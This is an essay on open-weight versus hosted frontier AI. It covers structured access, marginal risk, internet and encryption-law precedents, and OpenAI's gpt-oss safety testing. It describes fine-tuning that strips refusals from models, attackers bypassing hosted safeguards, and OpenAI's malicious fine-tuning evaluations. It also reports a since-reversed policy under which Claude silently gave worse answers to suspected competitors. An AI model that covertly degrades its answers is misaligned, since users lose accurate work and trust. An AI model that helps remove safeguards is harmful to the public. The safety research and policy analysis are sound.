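# Open access to frontier AI and the safeguards that regulation can attach to it

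## Ways of giving access to an AI model

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models available at a given time. A few companies build them, and each decides who else may use its models and how. With hosted access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and the public uses it through a website or a programming interface (an API), which lets other software send requests to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models this way. Other companies, including the Chinese developer Z.ai, publish the model itself as a file that anyone can download and run. Both are forms of open access because the general public can use the model, but the developer's powers after release are very different.

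If open access spreads, anyone may be able to build on the most capable models, as they can on the commercial internet. This raises three questions: whether the internet is a good analogy for AI, whether openness reduces misuse by giving defenders the same tools as attackers or instead increases it, and what a regulator could require of a company that provides open access and realistically expect to enforce. The answers depend partly on what a developer can still do about a model once strangers are using it.

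### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a long list of numbers that are set during training and hold what the model has learned. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, has 753 billion weights. At two bytes each, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive, though running the model takes far more powerful hardware than a home computer. Anyone with the weights and the hardware can use the model without the developer knowing.

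People who download a model can also alter it by fine-tuning, which is further training, usually on a small set of examples, that changes how the model behaves. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the harmless example of retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. The same technique can produce models like "badLlama", a variant of Meta's Llama without any of the original safeguards. The paper puts the cost of removing such safeguards at under $200. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to an American government agency, put the cost of creating a highly capable model at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which people who download an existing model for free don't have to pay.

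### From internal use to downloadable weights

Access to an AI model comes in degrees, although people often talk as if a model were either open or closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the company can use to systems whose every component is public. The table includes only the levels that matter most for misuse, and adds hosted fine-tuning.

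| Who can use the model | Filter and monitor use | Ban a user | Correct a fault | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selected partners, on the developer's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The public, by hosted access | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| Customers who fine-tune it on the developer's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
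| Anyone who downloads the weights | No | No | Only in a new version, which users may ignore | No, though the developer can take down its own copy |

If a developer only uses a model internally, the public cannot misuse it unless it is stolen, but outsiders also cannot check the developer's claims about it. Giving access to selected partners is slightly more open, and developers now do this mainly with models that are good at finding security flaws. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it let chosen security partners work with the model in controlled settings and held back the weights for two weeks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. This is meant to let defenders find and patch weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified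 such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

With public hosted access, a model may have millions of users, but every request still passes through the provider's servers. The provider can screen requests and answers, limit how many requests a user sends, and close accounts. It can also give the more dangerous abilities only to users who pass extra checks, which is called tiered access. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI illustrated the value of this control with a case in which it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Had the weights been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells hosted access, and the case doesn't reveal how many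 other groups escaped notice, but it is hard to dispute that hosting a model lets the provider detect and stop some misuse.

Shevlane (2022) named and defended this kind of arrangement in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, people can use a model as a tool but don't get the information they would need to alter or rebuild it. This requires controls on use, which determine who may do what with the model. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could turn away customers who want the model for that purpose, rather than remove medicine from its training data. Structured access also requires controls on modification and reproduction, because a user who can change or copy the model can escape the rules on use. One way to make a rough copy is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of the old one. A quota on requests makes this harder.

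Shevlane doubts that a developer could publish some parts of a model and withhold the dangerous ones. Researchers at Microsoft tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not use the model at all unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

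One worry is that structured access concentrates power in developers. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it, and that governments could set the terms of access themselves. The second point depends on governments doing so, because until then the developer sets the terms.

Safeguards on hosted models can fail too. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past them about half the time when given ten attempts. Fine-tuning on the provider's servers adds to the risk. The American lab Thinking Machines sells such a service, and concedes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it makes worse misuse possible than an ordinary interface does. But the provider keeps the weights, so it can monitor for misuse and cut off users.

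A developer that releases a model's weights for download gives up control over the copies people make. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model. The *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face, a website that stores models for others to download, later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. If Z.ai found a serious fault now, it could take down the page and publish a corrected model, but anyone who had kept the old file could continue using it.

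After a developer releases a model for download, others may still have a little control over its use. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that people run downloaded models on their own machines, on rented general-purpose computers, or through companies that specialise in hosting models. The specialist companies know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Concordia AI and Z.ai, argues that the largest open models chiefly help malicious actors with money and expertise, since others can't easily run or fine-tune them. But it adds that one skilled team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then obtain without any skill.

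Some developers have tried to limit access by letting only approved people download the weights or by starting with hosted access. Neither approach is reliable. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite it to show that such restrictions are hard to enforce. Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman.

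### Safeguards on the server and safeguards in the weights

Service-level safeguards include the filters, monitoring and account rules that run on a provider's servers. They also include customer checks, in which the provider verifies who a customer is and what they intend, as banks must. None of these safeguards is built into the model's weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside its model, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off. Tse and colleagues still think publishing one is worthwhile, because it prevents accidents and deters misuse by unskilled users.

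Built-in safeguards result from training and are part of the weights, so they stay with the model when the weights are released. The familiar kind is refusal, where the model has learned to decline harmful requests. Refusal is fragile, however. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid safety training, and fine-tuning on innocent data could weaken it by accident. Thinking Machines does not count refusals as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release.

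Developers can build a more durable safeguard by removing hazardous material, such as text useful for making biological weapons, from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In studies that Tse and colleagues review, models trained this way resisted malicious fine-tuning far more strongly than models patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool, and researchers have not yet worked out which training texts produce which abilities. The method looks most promising where danger depends on specific facts, such as laboratory protocols. It may work less well for hacking, if skill at hacking comes with skill at programming. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected, although Axios noted that Z.ai had also deliberately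 trained the model on hacking tasks.

### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

Companies and journalists often call downloadable models "open source". In software, where the term comes from, it means that anyone may read a program's source code, change it, pass it on and use it for any purpose. Nobel and colleagues compared the licence of Meta's Llama 3.2 with the standard definition and found that it did not meet the definition in several respects. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use the model, and the licence forbids a list of uses.

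Meta could fix those faults by rewriting the licence, but the missing training data is a deeper problem. With only the weights, an outsider can fine-tune a model but can't retrain it from scratch or change its basic design. Apple could build its Darwin operating system from other people's open-source code because it had the code itself, whereas someone who downloads Llama gets something closer to the finished program. "Open-weight" is the safer term, since it covers any model whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the code and training data are public.

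This matters more for competition and research than for misuse, because someone who wants to remove a model's refusals needs little more than the weights. A licence does little to stop them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Two decisions at OpenAI set the pattern for later practice. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version with 124 million weights because it was concerned about uses such as disinformation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, so the delay could only have postponed others' access to it. At the final release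 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. In June 2020 it released GPT-3 only through an interface. OpenAI (2020) explained that this would bring in revenue, that few others could afford to run so large a model, and that it could adjust access if harmful uses appeared. The company began with a private trial and reviewed each customer's application before the application went live. Shevlane counts GPT-3 as an early example of structured access, but not GPT-2, because there OpenAI had only chosen what to disclose and when.

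### Marginal risk

Nobody can recall published weights, so arguments about a release tend to focus on how much difference it would make. This is usually called marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Kapoor and colleagues centre their analysis on marginal risk, comparing open models with closed models and with older technology such as web search.

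The risk that a new model adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. In a hypothetical study, 2% of novices complete a harmful task with a search engine, 5% with the best existing open models, and 6% with a new model. The new model adds 1 percentage point compared with existing open models and 4 points compared with the search engine. The smaller figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to publish the new model, because the older models will stay in circulation either way. The larger figure measures how much open models have raised the success rate in total. Even 1 point isn't necessarily small, since it means 100 more successes if 10,000 people attempt the task.

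A fair test would also start by removing the refusals from the new model, as an attacker would, and from the baseline models. Thinking Machines did the first of these with its open-weight model, Inkling. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, found them comparable to existing open-weight models on biological, chemical and hacking tasks, and published the model. It used the narrower baseline, which was reasonable for a model that was not at the frontier.

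There are few good measurements of how much risk open-weight models add. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

The baseline also changes when a developer publishes a near-frontier model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3. The model then counts as part of what people "could already do", so the next release looks less risky by comparison. In the example, five further models that each add one point would raise the novices' success rate from 6% to 11%. Each would pass a test that allowed a one-point increase over existing open models, but the final rate would be 9 points above the rate with the search engine. Tse and colleagues therefore want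 developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time, as well as judging each release on its own.

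## The commercial internet as a model for AI

People who want frontier AI to be open often point to the internet, where anyone can launch a service without the network operator's permission. An industry letter from Microsoft (2026) similarly compares open-weight models to the open software on which earlier American companies built. Engineers and governments made the internet open through a series of separate decisions, only some of which have an equivalent in AI.

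### Open protocols and the end of the commercial ban

The internet runs on protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging data. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed the central ones, TCP/IP, in the 1970s with American military research money. TCP/IP splits data into small packets and labels each with a destination. The machines along the route only need to read the label, so someone who invents a new service only has to write software for the computers at either end. The designers published the specifications, and nobody needed a licence to use them.

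Tim Berners-Lee built the web on these protocols, and in 1993 his employer, the physics laboratory CERN, put the web's software in the public domain. The same year, the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge some organisations for the server software of Gopher, a popular rival to the web, and many users left. The software entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that this openness was not inevitable, because telephone and computer companies had every incentive to build a closed network. He credits the internet's openness to choices that people like Cerf and Berners-Lee made at the right moments.

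The internet's protocols were open, but businesses couldn't use the network as they liked. From the late 1980s, the main American backbone, the long-distance links that joined smaller networks, was NSFNET. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency, paid for it to serve research and education, and its acceptable use policy (AUP) limited commercial traffic. The agency relaxed the policy in stages, with significant changes in both 1991 and 1992, according to a 2015 mailing-list discussion, *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*. Living Internet reports that a change in March 1991 admitted companies' research arms, provided they were engaged in open scholarly work. That year, commercial networks also set up their own exchange to pass traffic to each other directly, according to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*.

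*Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) describes how the NSF then withdrew from running the network. In 1994 the agency chose companies, including the telephone operator Sprint, to run exchange points where commercial backbones could connect. The regional networks that depended on NSFNET had to find commercial providers by 31 October 1994, but all of them missed the deadline. The agency shut the backbone down on 30 April 1995.

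Public money had built the internet's first national backbone, and no single company controlled the internet when commercial traffic arrived. By contrast, companies built the leading frontier AI models and owned them from the start, although much of the underlying research came from universities.

### Carriage, liability and the 1997 framework

In the 1990s most home internet users connected over an ordinary telephone line. American telephone companies were common carriers, which meant they had to serve all customers on non-discriminatory terms. In decisions called the Computer Inquiries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) distinguished basic transmission, which it regulated, from the computer services that ran over the lines, which it mostly left alone. A telephone company therefore couldn't refuse to connect calls to an internet provider, even one that competed with it. According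 to the Internet Society, the internet's backbone networks had no regulatory obligation to exchange traffic with one another, but agreed to do so.

Congress dealt with liability in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. CompuServe, an online service that didn't review what it carried, had won a defamation case in 1991. In 1995, a New York court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A company therefore seemed safer if it didn't moderate. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and the service may remove material in good faith without losing that protection. The law has exceptions, including for federal crimes and intellectual property. It made running a website where millions of strangers could post much less risky.

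Section 230 may not protect AI companies as it protects internet platforms, because it covers information that somebody else provides, and a chatbot composes its own answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it doesn't cover generative AI.

In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set the government's general approach. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Governments were to avoid "undue restrictions" on online business, leave technical standards to the market, and legislate only where necessary, for example to prevent fraud or protect competition. The framework still supported some regulation, including non-discriminatory terms for online services to reach customers over telecommunications networks, and existing controls on the export of encryption.

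| What kept the internet open | Where it came from | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could use the protocols | Technical design, and the designers' choice not to charge | Published weights, for as long as developers keep publishing them |
| Businesses could use the backbone | Government policy | None needed, since companies built frontier AI |
| Telephone companies had to connect internet providers | Law | None in general; a developer can turn customers away |
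| Websites were rarely liable for users' posts | Law | Doubtful for text that a model writes |
| Online business faced few new rules | Government policy | Differs by country and is still changing |

Openness that came from technical design has lasted better than openness required by law. TCP/IP is as free to use now as it was in 1995, but the legal duty to carry traffic has changed repeatedly. The FCC declined to apply it to cable broadband in 2002, imposed it on broadband in 2015, repealed it in 2017 and restored it in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025. For AI, this suggests that a legal right to use hosted models would be fragile, whereas nobody can revoke access to weights that are already public. Open weights are still less permanent than an open protocol, because old weights lose value as better models appear and their developer can stop publishing new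 ones at any time.

### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

The closest precedent for restricting model weights is the dispute over encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Encryption software was useful to criminals as well as ordinary users, it ran on people's own computers, and nobody could recall it once it was online. The American government worried that foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications, so it classed encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to export them. Posting a program on the internet counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it.

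The export controls made legal products weaker. American browsers for foreign customers typically used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a researcher in France found one by trial and error in eight days. Americans could use 128-bit keys, which would take about 3 × 10^26 times as long to search. Many servers still accepted export-grade encryption long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make common browsers use it.

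The government also tried to build its own access into encryption. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. To find the right key, they needed a block of data sent with each call, which the receiving chip verified with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could generate random blocks until a fake one passed, which took about 65,000 (2^16) attempts, and then make encrypted calls without giving the government access. Use of the chip was voluntary and few people wanted it. The plan had collapsed by 1996. Anyone who wanted to avoid surveillance could use other encryption products. People can avoid a safeguard on hosted AI models in the same way if they can download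 an equally capable model without it.

### Bernstein v. United States

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make fun of the export rules. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which condense data into a short fingerprint, and Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, the academic paper that described the method and a set of instructions in English, though it later exempted the paper. He sued in 1995 and won in the district court. The government moved the controls from the State Department to the Commerce Department, so he had to challenge the Commerce Department's rules too.

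A panel of three appeal judges agreed with him by two to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The government argued that it was regulating what the software did, not any ideas in it. The majority replied that source code, the form in which programmers write, is meant for people to read, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, the kind of restriction on speech that American courts distrust most. The judges also found specific faults in the licensing system:

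- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more precise standard.
- They had 90 days to decide, but could refer a case to the President, after which there was no time limit.
- An applicant who lost could not go to court.

Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought the majority had treated encryption software as a text when it was really a tool. Most people want the software to encrypt messages, and very few want to read it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but he would not have struck them down for everyone.

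In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favour and decided to rehear the case before a larger panel. Before the rehearing, in January 2000, the government relaxed its rules so that people could publish encryption source code online without waiting for a licence, although they had to notify the government. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the district court, and Bernstein continued to argue that the new rules were too burdensome. That court dismissed his case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. Bernstein (2003) reports in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* that the judge relied on the government's assurances that it would not enforce several parts of the rules against researchers like him.

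The government gave up most of the controls before any higher court had finally ruled against it. It faced pressure from the litigation, from American companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors, and from online shopping's need for strong encryption. Citing *Bernstein* as binding precedent against restricting code is a mistake. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which was never withdrawn, is a better authority. The court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code. But it said that national security can outweigh that protection, and that judges should consider what a program does when they weigh a restriction. It sent the case back for a lower court to examine the new rules.

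### Whether the precedent covers model weights

Even if *Bernstein* were still good law, it might not cover weights. The Ninth Circuit wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive," and left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are closer to object code than to source code. A programmer can read a short program and explain its logic, but even an expert can't look at billions of numbers and see what they mean. People share weights mainly so that a computer can run the model.

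A defender of publication could reply that researchers learn a great deal from weights by running and analysing them. Rozenshtein borrows an answer from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that taking a padlock apart may be the best way to learn how it works. But that doesn't make selling padlocks speech, and if it did, almost everything would be speech. Rozenshtein still allows for exceptions, such as someone who publishes weights to protest AI regulation.

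This seems persuasive to me as far as sharing weights in order to run them is concerned, but no court has settled the matter.

 

*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also concludes that the First Amendment should not protect weights, but an article in Lawfare argues that laws aimed at language models regulate "pure speech" and should face the strictest review. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question open and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

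The faults the judges found in *Bernstein* show what those protections could be. A regulator would need clear criteria for refusing a release, a short deadline that officials can't extend indefinitely, and prompt court review. These conditions would make sense even if weights turned out not to be speech, because a developer needs to know what it has to prove and when it will get an answer.

American export policy has so far been less strict about published model weights than it was about encryption. In the 1990s, publicly available software was generally exempt from export controls, but encryption software was not. A 2025 rule on exporting advanced models exempted open weights, on the grounds that the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox*). The government began to rescind the whole rule in May 2025.

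In June 2026 the US government instead used export controls against two of Anthropic's hosted models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had represented Bernstein, compared this with the old encryption controls. The comparison is imperfect, since Bernstein wanted to publish his code, while Anthropic was selling access to models whose weights it kept. Giving someone access to a hosted model may not be an export, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

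### Where AI differs from the internet

A start-up in the 1990s could put a service online with a modest computer and free software. Building an application on somebody else's AI model is similarly cheap, so the comparison with the internet works well for applications. It is weaker for frontier models, because Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new one in the billions of dollars. Publishing a model's weights lets many more people adapt it, but doesn't give them the means to build the next one.

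Nobody owned the internet's protocols, and the telephone companies that owned the lines had a duty to carry traffic. In AI, the scarce parts are computing power and the best models. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, and cites research finding that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Applications that depend on a closed model also depend on the decisions of the model's developer. When OpenAI changed the interface to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly changes.

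**Tracing harmful use.** Internet providers and websites keep records that can often help investigators identify a user, although users can hide their identity. The host of an AI model has a record of users' requests, but a downloaded model leaves no such record, so investigators may learn of misuse only when it harms someone. In this respect, open weights are much more like encryption software than like a website.

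Open-source software is easy to repair collectively. The chipmakers Intel and AMD, for example, regularly send improvements to the operating system Linux, and its maintainers can check each change before they accept it. Nobel and colleagues explain that the same isn't true of open-weight models, because a fault is spread across a model's weights, and outsiders who lack the training data can't reliably trace its cause or predict what else a fix will change. Outsiders can fine-tune their own copy, but they have to do it again when the developer releases a new version. They have to leave deeper faults to the original developer, much as they would with a closed model.

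The internet's protocols stayed open, but the businesses built on them became concentrated. Brookings argues that the large platforms used openness "as a ladder for themselves", then shut others out by controlling data and distribution and making it hard for customers to leave. The internet is a weaker argument for open AI than it first appears, because open protocols helped newcomers start but didn't stop some of them from becoming gatekeepers.

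### The case for an open AI platform

Brookings draws the lesson that governments should act before a few companies control what everyone else needs. It wants data to be portable, systems to work together, and access to essential inputs to be non-discriminatory. Most of this concerns competition, and a government could pursue it without requiring anyone to publish weights. The usage figures also suggest that publishing weights is not enough, because customers still mostly chose closed models even though open ones were often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance.

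Konwinski is more concerned about research. He calls the present arrangement a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the best models only by joining a few companies or accepting their terms. His example is an Anthropic policy under which Claude could give worse answers, without notice, to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. The episode illustrates a problem with hosted access, because a company can also use the controls that stop dangerous requests to hinder its rivals.

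Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and he doesn't ask for openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, large computing resources and access to state-of-the-art models. He admits its budget wouldn't match those of the largest companies, but hopes its researchers will find ideas those companies overlook. Such a commons could address his complaint about research while vetting who uses the most dangerous models.

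Ben Brooks makes the most direct case for publishing frontier weights, in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He notes that OpenAI and Meta were both moving towards publishing weaker models and keeping their best ones closed. He argues that if AI becomes essential to the economy, this would produce "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents their tools from a few firms. With open weights, a hospital could test a model before relying on it, adapt it to its own work, and keep patients' data on its own machines. By then, developers had shared more than 140,000 variants of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

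Brooks concedes that open models are easier to misuse and harder to monitor or withdraw, but he thinks safety shouldn't depend so heavily on the developer. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. He therefore argues that governments should allow open models by default, and restrict one only on strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

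The main question is what to do while the evidence is uncertain. Brooks counts the benefits lost to a restriction against it, which is fair, since they are often left out. But unlike a release, a restriction can be reversed if it proves mistaken, which is a reason to require less evidence for a temporary delay than for a permanent ban. His argument also assumed that the best models of August 2025 gave malicious actors only negligible advantages. A year later, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, so the assumption now needs checking for each new model.

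Brooks would accept some duties for frontier developers. Developers might have to commission outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes, and document why they decided to publish. These duties suit open weights because a developer can complete all of them while it still controls the model.

### AI as a utility or a licensed technology

Others expect frontier AI to develop more like electricity. A few companies own very expensive plants, customers pay for what they use, and regulators often require the companies to serve everyone on fair terms. Frontier AI already has the first two features, and the non-discriminatory access that Brookings calls for would add something like the third. Even Konwinski lists electricity and railways alongside the internet as suitable comparisons.

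But a duty to serve everyone would conflict with safeguards. A telephone company had to connect a call without judging its purpose, while an AI provider is supposed to refuse some requests and ban some customers. A workable rule might require the provider to publish its conditions and apply them equally. The provider could then reject a customer for failing a security check, but not merely for being a competitor. Such a rule could work only for hosted models.

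The licensing of medicines and aircraft offers a stricter model, in which a government approves each product before sale. It lets the state make a decision that Brooks would leave to the developer. Licensing also usually depends on the regulator being able to act after sale, for instance by ordering pharmacies to stop selling a drug that proves dangerous. Regulators mostly lose that ability once a model's weights are open, so they would have to find the serious faults before release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that controls can still work after publication only at the right chokepoints, such as the companies that supply computing power.

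Frontier AI is easier to license than encryption was in one important way, because very few organisations can train a frontier model and a regulator has few to watch. The encryption program Snuffle filled fewer than four printed pages, and a competent programmer anywhere could write something similar. But some of the organisations that can train frontier models are in China, beyond the reach of an American or European licence, and they already publish strong models. If the best models remain hosted and downloadable ones follow some months behind, restrictions on the hosted models will mainly delay the spread of their capabilities. The value of that delay depends on how long it lasts and on whether defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the next open model could be used to exploit.

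## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing its weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights but fits on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller runs on a computer with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. Small companies and hobbyists can run these two, unlike the largest open models.

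OpenAI had postponed the release in July to do more safety testing. It then published its methods and results, and listed which changes outside reviewers had requested and which it had made. This gives regulators an unusually detailed example of what a developer can check before it gives up control of a model.

### Why OpenAI tested a modified model

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that this isn't enough, because the refusal rate describes the model as released and an attacker can alter it before using it. People can remove the built-in refusals from current open-weight models. Casper's late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, put the number of public models without safeguards at about 7,000.

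OpenAI used what it called malicious fine-tuning to make the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b it could, then tested them. One version no longer refused harmful requests but kept its general ability, and others also had extra training in biology or hacking. OpenAI kept these models private and described the training only in outline.

The result of such a test depends on how capable an attacker the testers assume. Wallace and colleagues assumed someone with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. This assumption was fairly generous to the attacker. The original training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour, so the main thing the imagined attacker lacked was OpenAI's expertise.

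OpenAI judged the results by its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. This was a realistic concern, since OpenAI had begun treating a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology the month before. The framework also covers AI that improves itself, but the team left this out because it thought gpt-oss was far from High in that category and that a little more training wouldn't change that.

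The team wanted to know whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to High, and whether the release would put open models well ahead of where they already were. For the first question, the comparison was o3, a hosted OpenAI model which the company had judged to be below High. For the second, which concerns marginal risk, the comparison was three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

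### The biology tests

OpenAI ran four main biology tests. Most used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, such as finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure. The expert scores come from scientists with doctorates, except on the long-form questions, for which OpenAI gives only an approximate figure.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
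|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Knowledge of each stage of making a biological threat | About 20% | Worse, though above the expert score | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge | Facts that people mostly learn in the laboratory or from colleagues | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | Worse, and below the experts | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
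| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in procedures that aren't online | 36.4% | Worse, and below the experts | Clearly better |

The modified model was good at answering questions about biology but much weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. Extra training aimed at that weakness didn't bring it up to the experts' level. This is somewhat reassuring, because a novice in a laboratory would need that kind of help. However, the tests measured only the model's answers, and no novice tried to use them.

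SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, also tested the modified model. On its four automated tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web search. R1-0528 was then the strongest open model available for comparison, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says those two models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly move the state of the art. The same model would have looked like a bigger step if OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier.

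The comparison was also biased toward overstating the risk that gpt-oss added. OpenAI gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to the three Chinese models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This makes the finding of a small marginal risk more believable, but it doesn't help determine whether gpt-oss was close to the High threshold.

### The hacking tests

To test hacking ability, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. It trained the model on 264 less specialised challenges and tested it on professional-level ones. The model's slight improvement could have been due to chance, and it scored three points below o3. OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks for the models to attack from start to finish, and every model, including o3, scored zero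 without hints.

Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses. The model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. It also rarely used its web browser, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4% of attempts.

An attacker could make up for some of this by trying repeatedly. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on their own machine, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

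These results were reassuring in August 2025, but they are weak evidence about later models. Poor general competence at long tasks limited gpt-oss, and developers are trying to improve that competence for ordinary reasons. A regulator that had taken the 2025 results as evidence about open models in general would have been wrong by the time of GLM-5.3, a year later.

### The decision to publish

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High capability level in either field, even after malicious fine-tuning. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and published the weights.

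Three outside reviewers commented on the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on debugging laboratory procedures and built TroubleshootingBench.

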